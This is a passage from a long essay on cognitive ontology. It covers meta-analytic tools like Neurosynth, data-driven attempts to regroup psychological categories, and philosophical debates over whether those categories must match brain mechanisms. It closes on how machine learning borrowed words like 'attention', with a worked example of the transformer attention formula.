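In *Large-Scale Automated Synthesis of Human Functional Neuroimaging Data*, Tal Yarkoni and colleagues (2011) presented Neurosynth, a program meant to cover far more studies than people could code by hand. It extracts from each published article the brain coordinates where the researchers reported activity and the words they used often. For each point in the brain, it compares the articles that often use a word such as "pain" with those that don't. It can then estimate how likely activity is given the word, and how likely the word is given the activity.

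By 2016 Neurosynth covered over 10,000 studies, and it later passed 14,000. The program makes many mistakes about individual articles. It can't reliably distinguish increases in brain activity from decreases, and an article may mention attention repeatedly without testing it. Yarkoni and colleagues accepted these errors so that they could cover more studies, and expected most of them to average out. That expectation is reasonable for random errors, but averaging doesn't help if a whole field misuses a word in the same way.

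Luke Chang and colleagues (2013) used the database to study the insula, part of which Lindquist and colleagues had examined as the supposed region for disgust. The front of the insula is active in nearly every sort of task, but they found that the terms its activity predicted best included task switching and response inhibition. They suggested that the region helps with goal-directed behaviour in general, which would explain why so many tasks activate it. A conventional review of one topic could not have shown this, because it would have left out the other tasks that activate the region.

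Gaël Varoquaux and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, used a smaller dataset with better labels. They combined 30 studies with 837 participants in total, covering 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 brain maps. They labelled each condition with terms based on the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology, a companion to the Atlas that describes tasks in detail, and trained a decoder to predict the terms from the maps. They tested the decoder on tasks left out of its training, so it could not succeed just by recognising one laboratory's design.

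The decoder predicted many of the terms successfully, which is good evidence that they capture something that carries over from one experiment to another. However, *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012) is mainly about the stimuli that people see or hear, the responses they make and the instructions they receive. A decoder that recognises when people are looking at faces confirms that "looking at faces" is a useful category, but not that "memory" or "attention" is.

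### Building categories from the data

These projects all examined how well brain data matched existing terms. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity and a Large-Scale Meta-Analysis* argues that the relations in existing atlases come mostly from psychologists' common sense, so researchers may miss relations present in the data. Several teams have tried to derive the groupings from the data instead.

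In an early attempt in 2012, Poldrack and others applied a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to the articles in Neurosynth. One topic included "narrative", "discourse" and "comprehension", and was associated with activity in the brain's language network. Another grouped "attention" with "auditory", "hearing" and "listening". These groupings are plausible, but they reflect which words researchers use together. People who study hearing often write about attention, whether or not the two share a mechanism.

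Elizabeth Beam and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Mapping Domains of Human Neurobiology*, relied more on brain data to form the groups. Using the text and coordinates of nearly 20,000 imaging articles, they first grouped brain structures by the words for mental functions that tended to appear in articles reporting activity there. They then paired each group of structures with the words most closely associated with it to form a "domain."

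To test the domains, Beam and colleagues set some articles aside and checked whether the same links between words and brain structures appeared in them. They did the same for RDoC and the DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The links within the new domains replicated better than those within either established framework.

This shows that expert committees had not found the grouping that best fits the imaging literature. But the new domains had an advantage, because Beam and colleagues derived and tested them on the same kind of articles. Committees designed RDoC and the DSM to help psychiatrists study or diagnose patients, so either framework could do worse on this test and still be better for its own purpose. The new domains also regroup familiar words and don't identify a process that psychologists had no word for.

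In *Uncovering the Structure of Self-Regulation Through Data-Driven Ontology Discovery* (2019), Ian Eisenberg and colleagues studied self-regulation without using brain scans. Self-regulation is roughly the ability to control impulses in pursuit of longer-term goals. Psychologists measure it with tasks, such as the stop-signal task, and with questionnaires that ask, for instance, whether someone often acts without thinking. Eisenberg and colleagues had 522 people complete 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires online, which took each person about ten hours.

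If all these measures reflect one capacity, people who score well on the tasks should also report good self-control. Eisenberg and colleagues found hardly any relationship between task scores and self-reports. They then used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores using a few underlying dimensions. They found five dimensions for the tasks and twelve for the questionnaires, and the two sets were barely related.

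They also checked which measures predicted behaviour outside the study, such as drinking and smoking. The questionnaires predicted it modestly and the tasks hardly at all. The comparison slightly favours the questionnaires because people also reported their own drinking and smoking, and someone who likes to appear disciplined might shade her answers to both.

Another possible explanation is that the task scores were too unreliable to correlate with anything. Many such tasks give unstable results for individuals, partly because psychologists designed them to produce the same effect in everyone. But the dimensions that Eisenberg and colleagues extracted were fairly stable when people repeated the tests, so unreliability is unlikely to be the full explanation. The tasks may measure what people can do when they try, and the questionnaires what they usually do. In either case, researchers should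 not expect a finding about one to hold for the other. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct.

### Do old terms produce old answers?

The main objection to these projects is that they are circular. If researchers label their studies with the old terms, an analysis of those labels will tend to return the old terms. Burnston points out that databases such as Neurosynth begin with the functions researchers already think they are studying. When no function has its own brain pattern, the database shows that something is wrong but not what should replace the old terms.

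In 2010, Lenartowicz and colleagues found that task switching was hard to separate from related processes. Three years later, Chang and colleagues reported it as one of the processes most strongly associated with the front of the insula. Neither group had made a mistake, since Neurosynth takes its terms from published articles and scientists were still writing about task switching.

Better labels would not entirely remove the difficulty, because concepts also affect which data exist. *Carving Joints Into Nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) calls such evidence "concept-laden". Scientists who accept a distinction tend to exaggerate the similarities within each category and the differences between categories, and to measure most carefully the properties relevant to the distinction. They also use the distinction to choose which experiments to run. Concepts can even change the phenomenon being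 studied, as Barrett thinks emotion concepts do.

Suppose one group of laboratories studies attention by having people search crowded displays, while another studies working memory by having them remember letters. A classifier will easily tell the two groups' brain scans apart, but the difference between displays and letters could explain this just as well as a difference between two mental processes. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that combine the tasks, such as a search through items held in memory, and neither group has much reason to run them if it regards the topics as separate.

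More data of the same kind won't fix this. If eighteenth-century hospitals had kept a database of a million patients with dropsy, but recorded only the swelling and its position, no analysis could have discovered the link with kidney disease. To find that link, Bright needed to know that some patients had protein in their urine.

The most convincing defense of the data-driven projects is that their results can count against the categories used to collect the data. Eisenberg and colleagues chose their tasks and questionnaires because psychologists said they measured self-regulation, but found that the measures didn't belong together. Lenartowicz and colleagues used the standard names for the parts of cognitive control and found some of them hard to tell apart. A biased sample of measures makes some discoveries impossible, but it doesn't guarantee that the old categories will survive.

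Another reply is that the old terms make successful predictions. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* reports an experiment in which researchers scanned 24 people during 44 task conditions. Experts listed the Atlas concepts that each condition seemed to involve, and the researchers used these lists to model each person's brain activity. The models predicted the activity for tasks left out of the fitting nearly as well as the noise in the data allowed, which should not have happened if the concepts were arbitrary. But a rival set of concepts might have predicted the same activity equally well, and researchers can't rule that out until somebody proposes one and tests it on the same scans.

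Researchers can also depend less on names by comparing tasks directly. *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy* (2026) proposes measuring how well a model trained on scans from some tasks can adapt, with little new data, to scans from another. If training on one task helps a lot with another, the two presumably have something in common, and researchers don't need to decide in advance whether it is "attention". This would suit Burnston, who wants a classification of tasks. But researchers would still take the tasks from existing research, so Dubova and Goldstone's objection applies here too.

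Burnston seems to be right that a database like Neurosynth can, by itself, reveal that a word has no selective relation to the brain, but not what should replace it. He is less persuasive about the later projects, since Beam's domains and Eisenberg's dimensions are specific alternatives that other researchers can test. Like Neurosynth, however, these projects rearrange existing words or measures, so a process that no laboratory has a task for will not appear in any of them.

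Automation could make the problem worse. *Leveraging transparent ontology learning to refine constructs in neuroscience* (Moreau and Wiebels, 2025) proposes refining the field's constructs with ontology learning, in which a program extracts concepts and their relations from text or data. Language models can now do much of this reading and labelling. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote the descriptions for an atlas of model features, and people checked a sample of them.

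A language model could help the Cognitive Atlas with tedious problems such as noticing that four entries describe digit span. But the model learned the vocabulary of psychology from the literature that the ontology is supposed to improve. If it groups two concepts, that may only mean that psychologists often mention them together, as with the 2012 topic model. Transparency would help, because critics need to see which passages or data led to a grouping before they can judge whether it tells us anything about the mind.

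### Which terms have laboratories changed?

Laboratories do not appear to have dropped or replaced any major term because of the Atlas or these analyses. The vocabulary changes that did take hold came from other kinds of research. "Declarative" and "nondeclarative" memory became standard terms through studies of patients with brain damage. Some laboratories have followed LeDoux in replacing "fear conditioning" with "threat conditioning", although the older phrase remains common.

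Psychologists still use the terms that the data-driven projects questioned, such as "self-regulation" and "task switching." In 2025, *Apples and oranges* complained that researchers still apply labels such as "working memory" inconsistently, using one label for different contrasts and different labels for the same contrast. Poldrack and his colleagues made nearly the same complaint when they introduced the Atlas fourteen years earlier.

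The Atlas may even help to keep some old terms in use. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization*, a 2025 study of blood flow in the brain, compared its maps with a list of mental processes. The researchers used the 124 of Neurosynth's 1,334 terms that also appear in the Atlas, including "attention", "emotion" and "fear". This prevented them from choosing terms to suit their results, but it left them with the categories whose standing is most in dispute.

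Some of this caution is sensible. Poldrack and Yarkoni doubt that any brain region or network corresponds neatly to working memory, yet they don't recommend abandoning the term. Its replacement might be a long list of separate mechanisms that nobody could use in practice, and they know of no general procedure for deciding when a concept is no longer useful. They would wait for a rival framework and see whether it leads to better research.

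Researchers also have practical reasons to keep an old word. A laboratory that stops writing "working memory" makes its papers harder to find for anyone searching for that phrase, and gains little unless others change too. The term "declarative memory" avoided this problem because it kept the word "memory". Neither Beam's domains nor Eisenberg's dimensions have names that fit so easily into what researchers already write.

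## Must psychological categories match mechanisms?

The case for splitting memory into different kinds relied heavily on studies of people with brain damage, and Lindquist's group used brain scans to argue against basic emotions. Both arguments assume that a psychological category can be wrong because the brain isn't organised that way. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fair test and, if it isn't, what else could make one set of categories better than another.

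### Replacing folk psychology

The philosopher Paul Churchland took the most radical position in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). Eliminative materialism is the thesis that folk psychology, our everyday conception of the mind, is so badly mistaken that neuroscience will eventually replace it instead of refining it. Churchland was mainly concerned with propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. These are attitudes towards a proposition, such as the belief that it will rain.

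1. People explain each other's behaviour with rough general laws. For example, someone who wants water and believes there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there. A set of laws like this is a theory, and theories can be false.
2. Folk psychology is a poor theory. It explains little about sleep, mental illness, learning or how someone catches a ball on the run, it has barely improved since ancient Greece, and it doesn't fit well with the other sciences.
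3. When scientists gave up theories with a similar record, such as alchemy, they also stopped believing in the things those theories described.

If all this is right, beliefs and desires probably don't exist, any more than the alchemists' spirits did. The philosopher William Lycan notes that nobody accepts this conclusion without qualification, and that Churchland and others endorsed it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet.

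Michael Anderson's work on neural reuse suggests what a replacement might look like. As the philosopher Joe Dewhurst explains in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Anderson wants to describe each brain region by its "personality", a profile of how much it contributes to many kinds of task. One region of the left parietal lobe, for instance, is most active in inhibition tasks and somewhat less active in tasks involving vision or motor learning. No everyday word corresponds to that profile, but its categories include "vision" and "inhibition", so the proposal still relies partly on the old vocabulary.

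Churchland's argument has a gap, because people can be badly wrong about something that exists. Ancient astronomers wrongly thought the stars were fixed to a rotating sphere, but the stars were real. If "memory" gets its meaning partly from the cases people have always applied it to, neuroscience could overturn most of what people believe about memory without showing that it doesn't exist. According to Dewhurst, Stephen Stich, another prominent eliminativist, gave up his version of the view because of a similar worry raised by Lycan. Nobody has a general rule for telling whether a given word is more like "star" or more like the name of an alchemical spirit, but "memory" looks more like "star", because researchers kept the word after finding that memory was several things.

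A weaker form of eliminativism avoids the problem. Dražil (2022), in *Lidová psychologie v současné neurovědě*, a Czech review of the debate, adopts Dominic Murphy's view that neuroscience doesn't have to conform to folk psychology, rather than the stronger view that neuroscience should replace it. On Murphy's view, researchers may start from everyday categories as long as they are willing to give them up.

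### Splitting by mechanism

Many neuroscientists and philosophers follow the rule of splitting a psychological category whenever they discover that different mechanisms underlie it. The argument is that a category should let us infer from some of its cases to others, and a discovery about one mechanism may not hold for another.

Francken and colleagues compare colour vision in people and in cephalopods such as octopuses. People have different receptors for different colours. Cephalopod receptors respond only to brightness, but when they lie beneath colour-changing skin cells, the animal can use those cells as a filter to tell colours apart. If so, what we know about human colour blindness probably tells us very little about an octopus. Scientists can also split categories too finely. The philosopher Richard Boyd's work on kinds suggests that separating things that behave alike and work alike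 adds detail without helping scientists predict anything more.

*Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) examines the limits of the rule. It first sets out the standard argument from H.M.'s case for splitting memory into declarative and procedural kinds, then compares it with the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's argument that the self is an illusion. Craver calls the two examples deceptively similar. One reason for caution is that almost anything complicated has parts that can fail separately. A car can lose its headlights and keep its brakes, but we don't conclude that the category "car" wrongly combines two kinds of thing. To justify a split, it helps to show that the parts also work independently in ordinary use and that findings about one don't carry over to the other.

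Craver later objected more generally that researchers can't apply the rule until they have decided where each mechanism begins and ends, and which mechanisms count as the same type. Because these decisions are partly conventional, Craver doubts that mechanisms can objectively settle disputes about categories. The causes are real, but which ones we group into a mechanism depends partly on what we want to explain. Someone explaining why a car slows down will include the brakes and leave out the radio, while someone explaining why the battery is flat may do the opposite.

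### Three problems with one circular solution

Francken and colleagues developed this objection into an account of three problems that anyone classifying mental capacities has to solve.

The operationalisation problem is to show that a task measures the capacity it is supposed to measure. Researchers rely on what Francken and colleagues call a task model, a set of assumptions about how the task engages the capacity and how the capacity then affects behaviour. In the stop-signal task, where people try to cancel a key press when they get a stop signal, the usual model describes a race between two processes. The cue to press the key starts one process, which prepares the key press, and the stop signal starts the other, which cancels it. If the stop signal comes late, the first process finishes before the second and the person presses the key by mistake. The accuracy of the usual measure of response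 inhibition depends on how accurate this model is, and a natural way to get independent evidence is to look at the brain.

That leads to the abstraction problem of deciding how much detail to use when comparing mechanisms. For example, people see unclear pictures better when they know what to expect. The brain might suppress the signals it predicted, so that only the surprising ones go further, or it might strengthen the predicted signals so that they win out over the others. Described loosely, both mechanisms use expectations to improve perception. In more detail they are quite different, since one suppresses the signals that the other strengthens. A researcher who finds both in the brain could therefore count them as one mechanism or two.

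The boundary problem is deciding what belongs to a mechanism and what is only a background condition. An electromagnet doesn't attract iron without a power supply, but it isn't obvious that the power supply is part of the magnet. Room temperature also affects the magnet's strength, but hardly anyone would count it as a part. Similarly, if the brain strengthens an expected image so that it prevails over competing images, the competing images could be part of the mechanism or part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists usually decide by subtracting the activity in a control condition, but then the choice of tasks determines what counts as part of the mechanism.

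These problems form a circle, because researchers compare mechanisms to find out whether two tasks measure the same capacity, but they need some idea of the capacity, and of how to measure it, to decide whether the mechanisms are the same. Francken and colleagues think researchers can still make progress, because they need not return to the tasks they started with. Two groups of studies on visual expectation, for example, had used lines, shapes and illusory contours, and had supported different mechanisms. Peter Kok and colleagues then taught people to associate sounds with striped patterns, so that each sound indicated which pattern to expect. Francken and colleagues think the results favour strengthening, at least for now.

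They compare this with the history of temperature, as told by the philosopher Hasok Chang. People never had a perfectly reliable measure to start from. They used the feeling of heat to build crude instruments, and eventually used better instruments to correct the feeling.

The comparison shows that a science can make progress despite this circularity, but not that cognitive neuroscience will. A set of tasks, capacities and mechanisms could fit together well just because nobody has tried a very different set. Francken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and leave open whether a science may have more than one stable arrangement. Their account is still a strong argument against the hope of reading the right categories directly from brain data. Brain evidence remains useful, though, because new findings can upset an arrangement that seemed settled.

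### Starting from tasks

If a capacity is so hard to pin down, researchers might do better to classify what people do in experiments. Burnston favours this approach, and *How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes a method for it, using working memory as a simplified, hypothetical example.

Researchers would first collect the tasks that published papers use to study working memory. They would then group the tasks in several ways, for instance by history, the brain activity they produce, and how similar experts judge them to be. Since these groupings may conflict, researchers would weight each one to suit the study's purpose and combine them. They would then test the result in its intended setting, and attach psychological labels only at the end. In the example, the tasks fall into two groups, which the paper labels "maintenance" and "manipulation". Repeating a list of digits only requires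 people to hold on to information, whereas the n-back task requires them to keep updating it.

The argument for the method is that researchers can agree much more easily on what happens in a task than on what the task measures. Brain data still count, but only as one criterion among several. The method is also meant to avoid the old mistake of operationalism, which in its strictest form defined each capacity by a single task, so that no two tasks could measure the same capacity. The method instead uses groups of tasks, which are broader than a single task but narrower than a category like "memory".

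The paper claims that this method doesn't presuppose a cognitive ontology. That seems too strong, because the first step is to collect tasks that researchers already associate with working memory. If researchers have always classified an important task as an attention task, it won't be in the collection. The method also leaves the hardest decision to the choice of weights, and the statistical procedure for combining them still has to be worked out. Two laboratories with different purposes could follow every step correctly and end up with different groups.

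### Several taxonomies for several purposes

Pluralists accept that outcome. The philosophers Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright defended pluralism about cognitive ontology in 2022, and Francken and colleagues hold a version of it. They reason that the world contains many overlapping causal patterns and different projects need different ones, so we shouldn't expect a single taxonomy to serve them all. A neuroscientist studying how cells store information may need finer divisions of memory than a doctor predicting how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress, and neither would be wrong to use the categories that work best for their purpose.

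Pluralism risks excusing almost any category, since someone can usually think of a purpose for it. Francken and colleagues guard against this by requiring every category to respect the causal structure of the world, though people may describe that structure in more or less detail. Dropsy wouldn't meet this requirement for a doctor choosing a drug, because the swelling alone doesn't show which patients will benefit, but it might for a nurse deciding who needs larger shoes.

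According to Dražil, Jacqueline Sullivan describes neuroscience as already in a state of "conceptual pluralism", in which researchers study quite different things under the same name, even in the case of memory. Francken and colleagues report that she thinks poor coordination between experimenters is holding back both explanation and classification. Having several taxonomies does no harm if people know which one a paper uses, but otherwise they will combine unrelated results.

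### Real kinds that cut across the brain

Khalidi agrees that psychological categories need not match neural ones, but he doesn't think this makes them less real. He defines a kind as a property or group of properties with systematic causal connections to other properties, a "node" in a causal network. This definition doesn't require a kind to have its own mechanism, so a category can pass his test of explaining and predicting well however the brain is organized.

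Khalidi also argues that we should expect a mismatch. Biologists are used to seeing the same structure do different jobs, as when feathers that had kept animals warm came to help them fly, and different structures do the same job, as with the eyes of insects and mammals. He adds that psychologists often identify a capacity partly by its surroundings and history, which neuroscientists mostly leave out. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. To explain this system, a psychologist has to mention the predators, the errors the monkeys make, and the advantages that may have led the calls to evolve. Even a complete description of the monkeys' brain cells would leave much of that out.

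A defender of the splitting rule could reply that history makes no difference to how a brain works now. If two people are in exactly the same brain state, but one remembers leaving her keys in a drawer and the other only seems to remember it, they will give the same answers to questions, and a drug will affect them in the same way. We can predict all of this without knowing which of them has the real memory.

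But we do need to know it to predict who will find her keys. Memories are useful because past events usually cause them, so a psychologist who ignored the difference would miss something important about what memory does for people. Khalidi's argument is persuasive for questions like this one but weaker for questions about treatment, because a drug or an operation acts on the brain as it is now. This may be why doctors have found dividing memory by brain system so useful.

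### A Kantian with a brain scanner

Gessell doubts that any of these approaches can identify the correct categories. Gessell's *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist* describes an imaginary researcher who secretly believes in the psychology of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. Hermann scans people while they reflect on propositions and finds the brain regions for Kant's "faculty of judgment", with smaller areas corresponding to different logical forms of judgment. When his department demands behavioural evidence, he provides it. His colleagues use the same methods, so they can't fault his, and they can't say why his categories are worse than theirs.

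Gessell thinks a real Hermann would succeed too. Brains are active during any task, and psychologists can nearly always find some effect in human behaviour. So finding a brain region for attention is weak evidence that "attention" is the right category, since researchers would have found one for a Kantian faculty if they had looked. He concludes that we should be instrumentalists, treating psychological categories as tools that are more or less useful but not true or false.

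Gessell considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Researchers could use brain data to choose between two categories, but this compares only categories that someone has already thought of. They could also look for patterns in the data without using any psychological terms. One team did this with scans of people at rest and found four networks. The patterns may have been new, but the team gave them existing labels based on earlier studies: "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual". Gessell is more hopeful about projects that build categories from the evolution of simple behaviours, though he thinks it is too early to judge them.

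Gessell's example from another culture is less convincing. A personality test developed in China measures a factor called Interpersonal Relatedness, which other theories of personality don't capture. The factor includes *ren qing*, roughly a concern for relationships. Gessell suggests there may be no fact about whether *ren qing* is real. But a realist could say that the Chinese researchers discovered a real trait that Western psychologists had overlooked.

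The legend's weakest point is that Hermann succeeds because Gessell says so. Real categories sometimes fail, as self-regulation did in Eisenberg and colleagues' study. Others have led to successful predictions, as the division of memory did when patients with amnesia slowly learned the monkeys' object task. Nobody knows whether Kant's categories would do as well.

Poldrack drew a different lesson from a similar story, about nineteenth-century phrenologists with a modern scanner. As Dražil explains it, the phrenologists would have found plenty of activity, but no regions that respond to only one faculty. On this view, selectivity is the test, and Hermann's results would need to pass it. Most current categories don't pass it either. Gessell therefore has a good argument against treating brain activity as proof of a category, but he hasn't shown that no evidence could favour one vocabulary over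 another.

### Same development, same capacity

Biologists faced a similar problem in deciding when two body parts count as the same. A bat's wing, a human arm and a whale's flipper look different and do different things, but they are homologous, meaning they are versions of one structure inherited from a common ancestor. In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu propose classifying mental capacities in a similar way.

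Krickel and Goddu borrow a recent account of homology by James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner, on which two traits are the same if the same kind of developmental mechanism produces them. The mechanism must be necessary for the trait, and its structure must be stable enough for biologists to trace through evolution. Krickel and Goddu apply this account to the mechanisms by which animals acquire mental capacities. Two species have the same capacity if the same mechanism of this kind produces it in both, however differently they use it.

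Human grammar and birdsong are a possible example. Grammar is far more flexible than birdsong, since people can combine words to express new meanings. But babies must hear speech and young songbirds must hear adult songs, and both practise first, babies by babbling and birds by singing an early, unformed kind of song. Some of the neurons that songbirds need to learn their songs also resemble cells in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu don't claim that these similarities are enough to show that grammar and birdsong are the same capacity. Someone would first have to identify the necessary parts of both developmental mechanisms and compare them.

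This approach usefully stops researchers from grouping two capacities just because the behaviour looks alike, but it doesn't escape the problems that Francken and colleagues describe. To say whether babies and birds share a developmental mechanism, we still have to decide how much detail to compare and which parts of a young animal's surroundings to include. Requiring each part to be necessary narrows the choice without removing it, since babies and birds also both need food and oxygen. The proposal also gives no obvious reason to use developmental history when the question is how an adult's brain works. Two capacities could develop in the same way and later depend on different circuits.

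### What everyday words are for

Dewhurst argues that everyday mental terms describe whole people. To say that someone believes it will rain is to say that she is disposed to act as if it will, perhaps by taking an umbrella. Dewhurst thinks Churchland, who attacked folk psychology, and opponents such as Jerry Fodor, who defended it, made the same mistake of treating it as a literal account of what goes on in the head.

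From this he concludes that no discovery about the parts of the brain could refute folk psychology. A sugar cube is soluble if it tends to dissolve in water, whatever chemists find out about its molecules. Likewise, someone can be forgetful even if no part of the brain corresponds to forgetfulness. Dewhurst regards such dispositions as real because the patterns in people's behaviour are real. He doesn't object to neuroscientists using very different categories in their own work. He points out that one revision suggested by Lenartowicz and colleagues would merge working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control into a single function. On his view, it doesn't matter that this grouping has no meaning in ordinary conversation.

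Churchland had already objected to a similar defence. He pointed out that an alchemist could have defined a metal with the spirit of mercury as simply one disposed to shine and to melt when heated. No discovery in chemistry could then have refuted the alchemist, but chemists were still right to drop the spirits. Dewhurst can answer that everyday mental words are much more useful than the alchemist's, since people regularly use them to predict each other's behaviour successfully. He admits that this success is patchy, especially with mental illness. He also expects psychiatry to change some everyday speech, much as psychoanalysis introduced people to "the unconscious".

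His defence protects everyday terms from discoveries about the brain, but not from discoveries about behaviour. If "self-control" refers to a disposition of the whole person, then people who show it in one setting should tend to show it in others. Eisenberg and colleagues needed no brain scans to find the mismatch between task scores and self-reports. That mismatch suggests that the word covers more than one disposition, though it doesn't show that nobody has self-control.

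### One capacity, four verdicts

These positions can lead to different conclusions about response inhibition. Suppose researchers made three discoveries, all hypothetical. First, people use different circuits to stop a key press at a signal and to resolve the conflict in the Simon task, where the stimulus and the correct button are on opposite sides. Second, the circuit sheep use to stop their movements differs from the human one in adulthood, although both develop by the same mechanism. Third, people who do badly at either task also tend to be impulsive in daily life.

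| Position | Do the two tasks measure one capacity in people? | Do people and sheep stop by the same capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting rule | No, because the circuits differ | No, if the difference between the adult circuits matters |
| Task ontology for a clinic | Yes, if predicting impulsive behaviour gets the most weight | Probably, since both do the stop-signal task, unless brain data get more weight |
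| Cognitive homology | Unknown until someone compares how the two circuits develop | Yes, because the same mechanism produces both |
| Dewhurst's view | A question for scientists, which leaves everyday talk of self-restraint alone | The same everyday word can apply to both if they behave alike |

The answers differ partly because they address different questions. A company testing a drug for impulsiveness on sheep should follow the splitting rule, since the drug would act on the adult circuit and might do nothing for people. Homology is more useful to a biologist who wants to know when animals evolved the ability to stop themselves. Someone deciding whether to trust a friend to go home after two glasses of wine doesn't need to know about either circuit.

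Cases like this support pluralism, but they also show that purposes alone don't determine which categories are worth keeping. If doing badly at one task predicted nothing about the other task or daily life, clinicians would have no reason to group the two tasks together.

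## What do "attention", "memory" and "hallucination" refer to in machine learning?

Neuroscientists inherited words like "memory" and then tried to find out what those words referred to in the brain. Machine learning researchers often start with something they have built, or an error they have noticed, and borrow a word for it from psychology. This makes it fairly easy to say what "attention" refers to in a language model, because engineers published the formula. But researchers can know the formula without knowing whether any of psychologists' findings about attention apply to it.

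### Names given in hope

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead other people and above all himself. McDermott advised naming the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in a summary of the paper with the same title, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

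Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies the warning to the names of tests. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and programs could often score well by using statistical patterns in the questions. Yet by 2021 the best programs had beaten human scores on both tests, and headlines had announced that computers read better than people. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a test's name is still not evidence of what the test measures.

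People usually defend such words as shorthand. When AlphaGo's lead researcher described what the Go program "thought" during a match, he presumably didn't mean that it had thoughts like a person's. Mitchell grants this, but suspects that the shorthand also affects how experts think about their systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts these terms if people make their scope explicit and keep comparisons of function separate from claims about underlying capacities. A paper that uses "attention" and gives the formula meets this reasonable condition, but a news story that uses the word rarely does.

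Avoiding mental words altogether would be hard. *AnthroScore* (2024) describes a double bind in which such metaphors encourage misconceptions, but people often have to address language models as if they were human to get the best results.

### Borrowing in both directions

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, argue that a new science lacks words for what it studies, so it takes them from neighbouring fields, along with some of their associations. AI took "learning", "neuron", "memory" and "attention" from the sciences of the mind and brain. John McCarthy said he came up with "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried the more neutral "complex information processing", but McCarthy thought this failed to identify the field, since anyone could claim to process complex information.

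Brain scientists also borrowed "encoding", "channel", "filtering" and "signal-to-noise ratio" from information theory and computer science. In 1967 Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* compared the psychologist's job to working out how somebody had programmed a computer.

Computing and psychology have borrowed terms from each other, which can make the fields seem to agree more than they do. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, an early computer, used "memory" for the part that holds numbers and instructions. Psychologists later described human memory in terms of encoding, storage and retrieval. If an engineer notices that a language model also stores and retrieves information, some of the resemblance to human memory may come from the shared vocabulary.

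Floridi and Nobre hope that AI's mental terms will become as harmless as "horsepower". James Watt observed that a mine horse could lift about 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, and used this figure to show customers what a steam engine could do. Nobody now takes the term to mean that engines resemble horses. But Watt's term came with a measurement, so customers knew exactly which property of horses it referred to, whereas researchers named a step in a translation program "attention" without first measuring human attention.

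### The operation called attention

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes that program. Earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and translated from that list, but they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues' network kept a separate list for each word of the original. For each word of the translation, it calculated how relevant each list was and took an average of the lists, weighted by relevance. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, for example, it gave most weight to "Area" while producing "zone", which comes first in French.

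Bahdanau and colleagues named their model RNNsearch and mostly described its operation as a soft search or alignment. They added that, intuitively, it "implements a mechanism of attention". The model would have worked the same way if the name "soft search" had caught on instead.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around a version of this operation:

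Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √dₖ) V

The model multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned tables of weights, which gives three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. Q, K and V stack these lists for all the tokens. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides what the lists represent. People often explain the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what it offers, and the value as what it passes on, but this is only a useful way to remember them.

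To update a token, the model multiplies the numbers in that token's query by the matching numbers in each key and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It divides each score by the square root of dₖ, the length of a key, because longer keys tend to give larger scores, which make training difficult. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

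As an example with invented numbers, suppose a text begins "Rex barked. He" (ignoring the full stop). The model is updating "He", whose query is (2, 0, 2, 0). Each key has four numbers, so the model divides the scores by 2, the square root of 4.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (6, 0) |
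| barked | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 6) |
| he | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The first number of the output is 0.665 × 6 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 = 4.48. The same calculation gives 1.03 for the second. Most of the output comes from "Rex", which could help the model treat "he" as referring to Rex. Vaswani and colleagues used eight attention heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own learned weights, so that different heads could pick up different relations between words.

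### How it compares with human attention

Floridi and Nobre call the similarities between the two kinds of attention "superficial and negligible". That seems a little too strong, since in both cases some information gains influence while the rest loses it. But most of what psychologists mean by the word is missing from the formula.

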